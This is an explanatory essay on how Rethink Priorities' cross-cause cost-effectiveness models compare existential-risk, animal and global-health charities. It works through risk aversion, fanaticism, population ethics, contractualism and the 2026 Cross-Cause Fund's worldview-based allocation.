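Michael St Jules and Grilo also objected that the model left out the long-run effects of health and animal charities. If economic growth changes the risk from AI, for instance, a health charity that affects growth also changes that risk slightly. When the future is worth 10⁷⁰ lives, even a tiny change in risk matters enormously, so the causes should differ by much less than a factor of 10²⁰. Stein-Perlman agreed that this made the true ratio smaller, but said it confirmed that the model was missing something important.

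Calebp would have included effects on growth but expected most of them to be negligible. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, argued that speeding everything up would not by itself reduce the risks that humans create. Both points suggest that existential risk work could keep a large advantage, but they don't justify giving other causes a long-run effect of exactly zero. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the best health charities raise or lower the risk of extinction, so adding these effects would widen the uncertainty without clearly favouring either side.

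### How a correlation could reverse the result

The CCM draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would settle space quickly, the expected value of existential risk work might become massively negative.

Suppose slow settlement and settlement ten times as fast are equally likely. A future with slow settlement is worth 1 unit, and one with fast settlement is worth 1,000. When a project changes whether extinction happens, it causes extinction 30% of the time and prevents it 70% of the time.

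- **No correlation:** the chance of backfire is 30% in both futures. The expected value is (0.7 − 0.3) × 500.5 ≈ +200.
- **Correlation:** the chance of backfire is zero with slow settlement and 60% with fast settlement. The expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) × 1,000 ≈ −100.

The project backfires 30% of the time in both cases, but its expected value changes sign in the second because the harm falls mostly in the futures that matter most. Even billions of independent samples would not reveal this problem.

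The team did not claim that this correlation exists. Other correlations could favour existential risk work, for example if a civilization that spreads quickly is harder to destroy. Shiller thought independence might be the best available assumption without a reason to expect a particular correlation. But the possibility that a correlation could reverse a long-run result is a good reason to distrust even its sign.

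### Should estimates of the far future count for less?

Bernard concluded from the data on development trials that longer-range estimates deserve less weight, because uncertainty about a project's impact grows with time. The argument uses Bayesian updating, which combines a prior belief with a new estimate and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

In a simple case where both the prior and the estimate follow a bell curve, the weight on the estimate is:

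Weight = variance of prior / (variance of prior + variance of estimate)

If the estimate and the prior both have a variance of 1, the estimate gets a weight of one half. If the estimate's variance grows to 9 over a longer horizon while the prior's stays at 1, the weight falls to one tenth. Someone who expected a project to have little effect would then shrink a very large estimate towards zero. The CCM averages the outcomes that follow from the user's inputs, without this adjustment.

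The review *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, subtitled "The Good and the Gaps", doubts that results from development trials apply to other kinds of project. Bernard's data cover at most 20 years, far short of the CCM's default horizon of a thousand. A commenter on the review made the more basic objection that the prior may also become less certain over time. If the variances of the prior and the estimate both grow from 1 to 9, the estimate's weight stays at one half, and distance in time is no reason for an extra discount. Bernard's conclusion therefore requires the estimate's uncertainty to grow faster than the prior's, but the commenter's intuition was that they grow at the same rate.

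The review also suggests looking for projects whose effects do not fade. Humanity can survive one danger and still die out in the next, so reducing extinction risk today may not have a lasting effect. But if the first very powerful AI sets the values that guide the future, influencing those values could matter for as long as the AI lasts. The review calls this speculative and notes that later extinction could undo the benefit.

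## Does the ranking survive aversion to risk and other moral views?

The high expected value of existential risk work comes from small chances of enormous payoffs. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy asks whether someone who would take a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people would also take a 1 in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion. Someone who maximizes expected value must treat the two gambles as equally good.

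### Fanaticism

Fanaticism means preferring any chance of an enormous good, however small, to a certain modest good, if the enormous good is large enough. Expected value maximization leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because a larger payoff can always offset a smaller probability. In the introduction to CURVE, Rethink Priorities gives the example of a stranger who claims magical powers and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today. If you maximize expected value and aren't completely certain that the stranger is lying, a big enough promise makes it rational to hand over the wallet.

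The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly with an argument that proceeds by small steps. A 99.9% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a 99.8% chance of saving a hundred seems better still. After about 13,800 such steps, the chance of success is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, you have to deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, or accept that at some step a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let a choice between charities depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect.

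CURVE does not answer these arguments directly. Fanaticism has implausible consequences, and Rethink Priorities' leaders had doubts about every decision theory. These are good reasons to check whether a ranking holds under several theories, but they don't show that expected value is wrong.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

The sequence distinguishes three attitudes that people often lump together:

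- Aversion to bad outcomes gives extra weight to the worst states the world could end up in.
- Difference-making risk aversion is reluctance to take actions that are likely to achieve nothing or to make things worse.
- Ambiguity aversion is a preference for gambles whose probabilities you can estimate with confidence.

Duffy illustrates ambiguity aversion with a project that has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,800. In expectation, it saves a net 18 lives. But if both probabilities are really 2%, it loses a net 12 lives in expectation, and someone averse to ambiguity would hesitate because of that possibility.

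The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a standard way to model aversion to bad outcomes. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Start with the worst value, then add each improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse and values a 1% chance of 1,000 units at 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 units, so they prefer 5 units for certain. Someone who maximizes expected value prefers the gamble, because its expected value is 10 units.

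This weighting makes long shots less attractive but does not rule out fanaticism. If the prize rises from 1,000 units to more than 50,000, the risk-averse person prefers the gamble too.

### Why the kind of aversion matters

Risk aversion can favour existential risk work or count against it, depending on what you apply the formula to. Suppose survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of extinction is 10%. The table compares a certain gain of 1 with two projects that affect this chance, using squared probabilities for both kinds of aversion.

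| Option | Expected value | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain gain of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% chance of preventing extinction | 1 | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.7% chance of preventing it, 0.3% chance of causing it | 0.4 | 0.72 | −0.59 |

Someone averse to bad outcomes looks at the state of the whole world. The first project raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, so its value to this person is 0.91² × 100 − 0.9² × 100, or 1.81. The project is like insurance for them. If extinction were more likely than not, squaring would instead reduce the project's value. Someone averse to making no difference looks only at what the project changes, which is nothing in 99 cases out of 100.

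Because the project in the last row could backfire, a larger future wouldn't make it worth doing. Multiplying every value by a trillion also multiplies the −0.59. With squared probabilities, the project would be worth doing only if it were almost 300 times as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it. By contrast, a project that could fail but never backfire would look good if the future were large enough.

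### Pettigrew's objection

Aversion to bad outcomes favours preventing extinction only if extinction is among the worst outcomes. In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that a long future could also contain enormous suffering. A risk-averse person who gives extra weight to that possibility might have reason to hasten extinction.

Suppose a good future is worth 100, a terrible one −100, and extinction 0. If humanity survives, the future has a 70% chance of being good and is otherwise terrible. Survival then has an expected value of 40, but if the chance of a good future is squared, its value falls to −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2. With this weighting, survival is worse than extinction when the chance of a terrible future is above about 29%.

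Duffy's model does not test this possibility. Its eight states of the world combine whether hens are suffering, whether shrimp are suffering, and whether a catastrophe has destroyed the value of the future. None is a long future full of misery, and the CCM can't represent one either. The finding that outcome aversion helps existential risk work therefore depends on the assumption that survival is very likely to be good.

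### The CCM's risk-weighted results

The CCM reports each project's expected value and its value under several risk weightings. Putera's notes on the default run also give the lowest and highest of these results, in DALYs per $1,000.

| Project | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Good global health project | 31 | 39 |
| Generic chicken campaign | 221 | 717 |
| Generic carp project | 2 | 36 |
| Generic shrimp project | 0 | 8 |
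| Portfolio of biorisk projects | 0 | 132 |
| Nanotech Safety Megaproject | −10 | 73 |
| AI Misalignment Megaproject | −56 | 154 |

The chicken campaign's lowest value is above every other project's highest. The health project's value barely changes, because the project had a positive effect in every sample. The AI megaproject ranges from about four times as good as the health project to worse than doing nothing, even though the inputs stay the same.

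The biorisk portfolio's lowest value of 0 is weak evidence that it can't backfire. More than 99.9% of its samples showed no effect, so the run may have contained too few backfires for a risk-averse weighting to penalize. The AI figures are steadier, but Grilo got a much higher expected value for the AI megaproject, which shows that the chicken campaign's lead also depends on the settings.

### How much aversion is enough?

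Duffy measures difference-making aversion with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximizes expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. According to Rethink Priorities, the safer existential risk projects are still worth funding at low levels of aversion, but not at moderate levels. Someone who would need at least a 3% chance to take the gamble would not fund any of the existential risk projects in Duffy's report.

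This is a mild degree of caution. Many people who don't consider themselves risk-averse might want better odds than 3% before letting ten people die. If the weighting is a power of the probability, the 3% threshold corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. Squaring the probability, as in the examples above, would raise the threshold to 10%.

The report compares two existential risk projects, one of which is more likely to fail or backfire but does more good in expectation. Duffy values each project twice, once assuming that the benefits of averting a catastrophe last 100 to 1,000 years and once assuming that they last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

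Over the longer period, existential risk work is between 5 and 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best options, under both expected value and aversion to bad outcomes. Over the shorter period, it is about as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns. But with even slight aversion to making no difference, the riskier project ranks below doing nothing. Cage-free campaigns remain more than ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets under almost every setting. Their value becomes negative only at the highest level of one model, which gives extra weight to outcomes in proportion to how harmful they are.

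In these results, a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This standard is demanding because it gives no credit for reducing a risk if the catastrophe would not have happened either way. Duffy therefore also tries a version in which lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as a difference, and the donor is averse to ambiguity about how much a project lowers it. In this version, the safer project stays valuable, while the riskier one loses much of its value and becomes harmful at higher levels of aversion.

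Duffy's other report, on the next few generations, shows the same pattern. Two of its scenarios have almost the same expected value, at 188 and 200 DALYs per $1,000, and both have a 90% chance of affecting the risk. Any effect has a 90% chance of being good in the first scenario and a 55% chance in the second. A donor with slight difference-making risk aversion would rate the second as worse than doing nothing but would still find the first worth funding. If the donor counts changes in probability, both stay positive. At the higher level of ambiguity aversion, only two of the scenarios that Duffy considered possible do better than malaria nets. Both have a 90% chance of an effect and a 90% chance that the effect is good.

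Risk aversion can also change rankings within a cause. Duffy models a campaign for road safety laws that has about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as malaria nets. If failure achieves nothing, squaring the probabilities cuts the campaign's value by about three-quarters.

Difference-making aversion can lead a group of donors to do less good. For example, 10,000 donors might each choose between 5 units of good for certain and an independent 1% chance of 1,000 units. If they all square their probabilities, they all take the certain option and produce 50,000 units. If they all gambled, they would almost certainly produce far more, 100,000 on average. This objection has less force for extinction, because humanity survives or dies out only once, so donors' separate gambles on it do not average out in the same way.

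### What if future people count for less?

CURVE has no separate post on population ethics, which deals with how to value lives that may or may not come into existence, but the CCM assumes an answer. Rethink Priorities measures future value by adding up years of life, weighted by welfare, so a year lived by someone born in 2900 counts as much as a year saved today. This matches totalism, the view that a world is better the more total welfare it contains.

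On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off, so on a strict version, extinction is bad mainly because it kills those alive at the time. If 8 billion people would each have lived another 40 years, that is a loss of 320 billion years of life. Over its default horizon of a thousand years, the CCM puts the loss at roughly 10 trillion, about 30 times as much. If nearly all of the AI megaproject's benefit comes from preventing extinction, its expected value would drop from 154 DALYs per $1,000 to about 5 in Putera's run, below the good health project's 39, and from 1,611 to about 50 in Grilo's, still above it.

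A strict person-affecting view could put existential risk work below global health even without risk aversion. It would also weaken the case for cage-free campaigns, since most of the hens they help have not hatched yet. A milder version, which counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, preserves that case but still does not count making a long future possible as a benefit.

### Contractualism

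Contractualism goes further, because it changes how to compare people's interests. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* explains the theory with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. You can free Jones only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. A contractualist would say you should free Jones, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong, and the viewers' complaints can't be added together.

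When benefits are uncertain, Fischer's report measures the strength of a person's claim largely by their expected gain. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Someone with 40 years left to live gains about 21 minutes. If a malaria net lowers a child's risk of death by 1 in 500, and the child would otherwise live another 60 years, the child gains about 44 days. The first project saves an expected 320,000 years across 8 billion people, but a contractualist compares what each individual gains, which is 44 days for the child and 21 minutes for the other person.

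Future people's claims are weaker still, because any particular future person has only a minuscule chance of existing and so has almost nothing to gain in expectation, even if their welfare matters as much as ours. That is why Fischer's report ranks the surest global health work above existential risk work. Under the theory, the number of people can matter when their claims are of similar strength. For example, it may be right to save many people from paralysis rather than one from death, but preventing any number of papercuts would not outweigh preventing the death.

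A reader of the forum version of *If contractualism, then AMF* doubted that this reasoning supports malaria nets. Suppose Mary has a rare disease that will almost certainly kill her, and a cure costs $1 billion. Mary stands to gain decades, while a child who receives a net gains weeks in expectation, so Mary's claim seems far stronger, even though the same money could save 200,000 children if nets save a life for around $5,000. This is a serious problem for Fischer's recommendation of nets, but it does not help the case for existential risk work, which offers each person a smaller expected gain than Mary's or the child's.

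### The 2026 Cross-Cause Fund model

Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* that aversion to risk or ambiguity can justify dividing donations among charities. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of producing 2 units from your whole donation, or 1 unit from half of it. You expect to produce 1 unit whether you give everything to one charity or split the money equally. But if you account for risk aversion by squaring the probability of producing at least each amount, giving everything to one charity is worth 0.5 and splitting is worth 0.625, because splitting makes you less likely to achieve nothing.

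The Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, splits its donations this way. In announcing it, Rethink Priorities credited earlier work on animals' capacity for welfare, the CURVE sequence, and a later sequence called CRAFT, which included a tool for building portfolios, but did not mention the CCM. The fund's model continues the same line of research, but there is no evidence that it reuses the CCM's design or code.

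The newer model first simulates how much good each fund does. It then scores the results under several "worldviews", each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk, and treatment of the future. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example with $10 million to allocate and a worldview that values only humans. Only the attitude to risk changes between the scores below.

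| Fund | Risk-neutral | Sceptical of extreme benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

All the money goes to Sentinel Bio under the risk-neutral view and to GiveWell under the sceptical view. The sceptical setting counts the lowest 97.5% of simulated outcomes in full, then reduces the weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. If a project succeeds in 2% of simulations and backfires in 1%, this removes nearly all the successes and keeps every backfire, so the scores become hugely negative. A setting that discounted extreme harms just as steeply could give a very different result.

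Suppose that, in the same example, someone is unsure which attitude is right and gives the sceptical view 80% credence and the risk-neutral view 20%. If each view controls its share of the money, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. If the model instead averages the scores, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million, even if the risk-neutral view has only 5% credence. Davis and Wildeford left this problem unsolved in 2023. The launch version combined nine methods, and the current one combines six. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the organisation favours methods in which the worldviews bargain over the budget, partly to stop one extreme view from getting the whole budget.

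The treatment of time is just as influential. Each worldview gives a weight from 0 to 1 to each of six periods, the last of which starts 500 years from now. In the example above, the last period has a weight of 0.1. Cutting that weight to one in a trillion would still leave Sentinel Bio far ahead of GiveWell on the risk-neutral view, so in practice it matters only whether the weight is zero. At launch, five of the fund's 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, gave zero weight to everything more than 100 years away.

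In comments on the launch post, Duffy said that the model largely assumes a time of perils, the hypothesis that CURVE had questioned. The team chose it partly because many people working on catastrophic risks accept it and partly to make the calculation tractable. Duffy called the lack of other risk trajectories a weakness, and conceded that the time weights did not properly separate two reasons for ignoring the far future: having no idea how our actions will affect it, and caring less about people who don't exist yet.

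The current version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, has separate factors for effects that fade, effects whose direction we can't predict, and the moral weight of years lived by people born later. A user with a person-affecting view can now lower that weight without also claiming ignorance about the future. Contractualism is harder to include because the model adds up effects across people and gives each option a single score. For theories that reject this kind of adding up, the model uses stand-ins that approximate their recommendations but not their reasoning.
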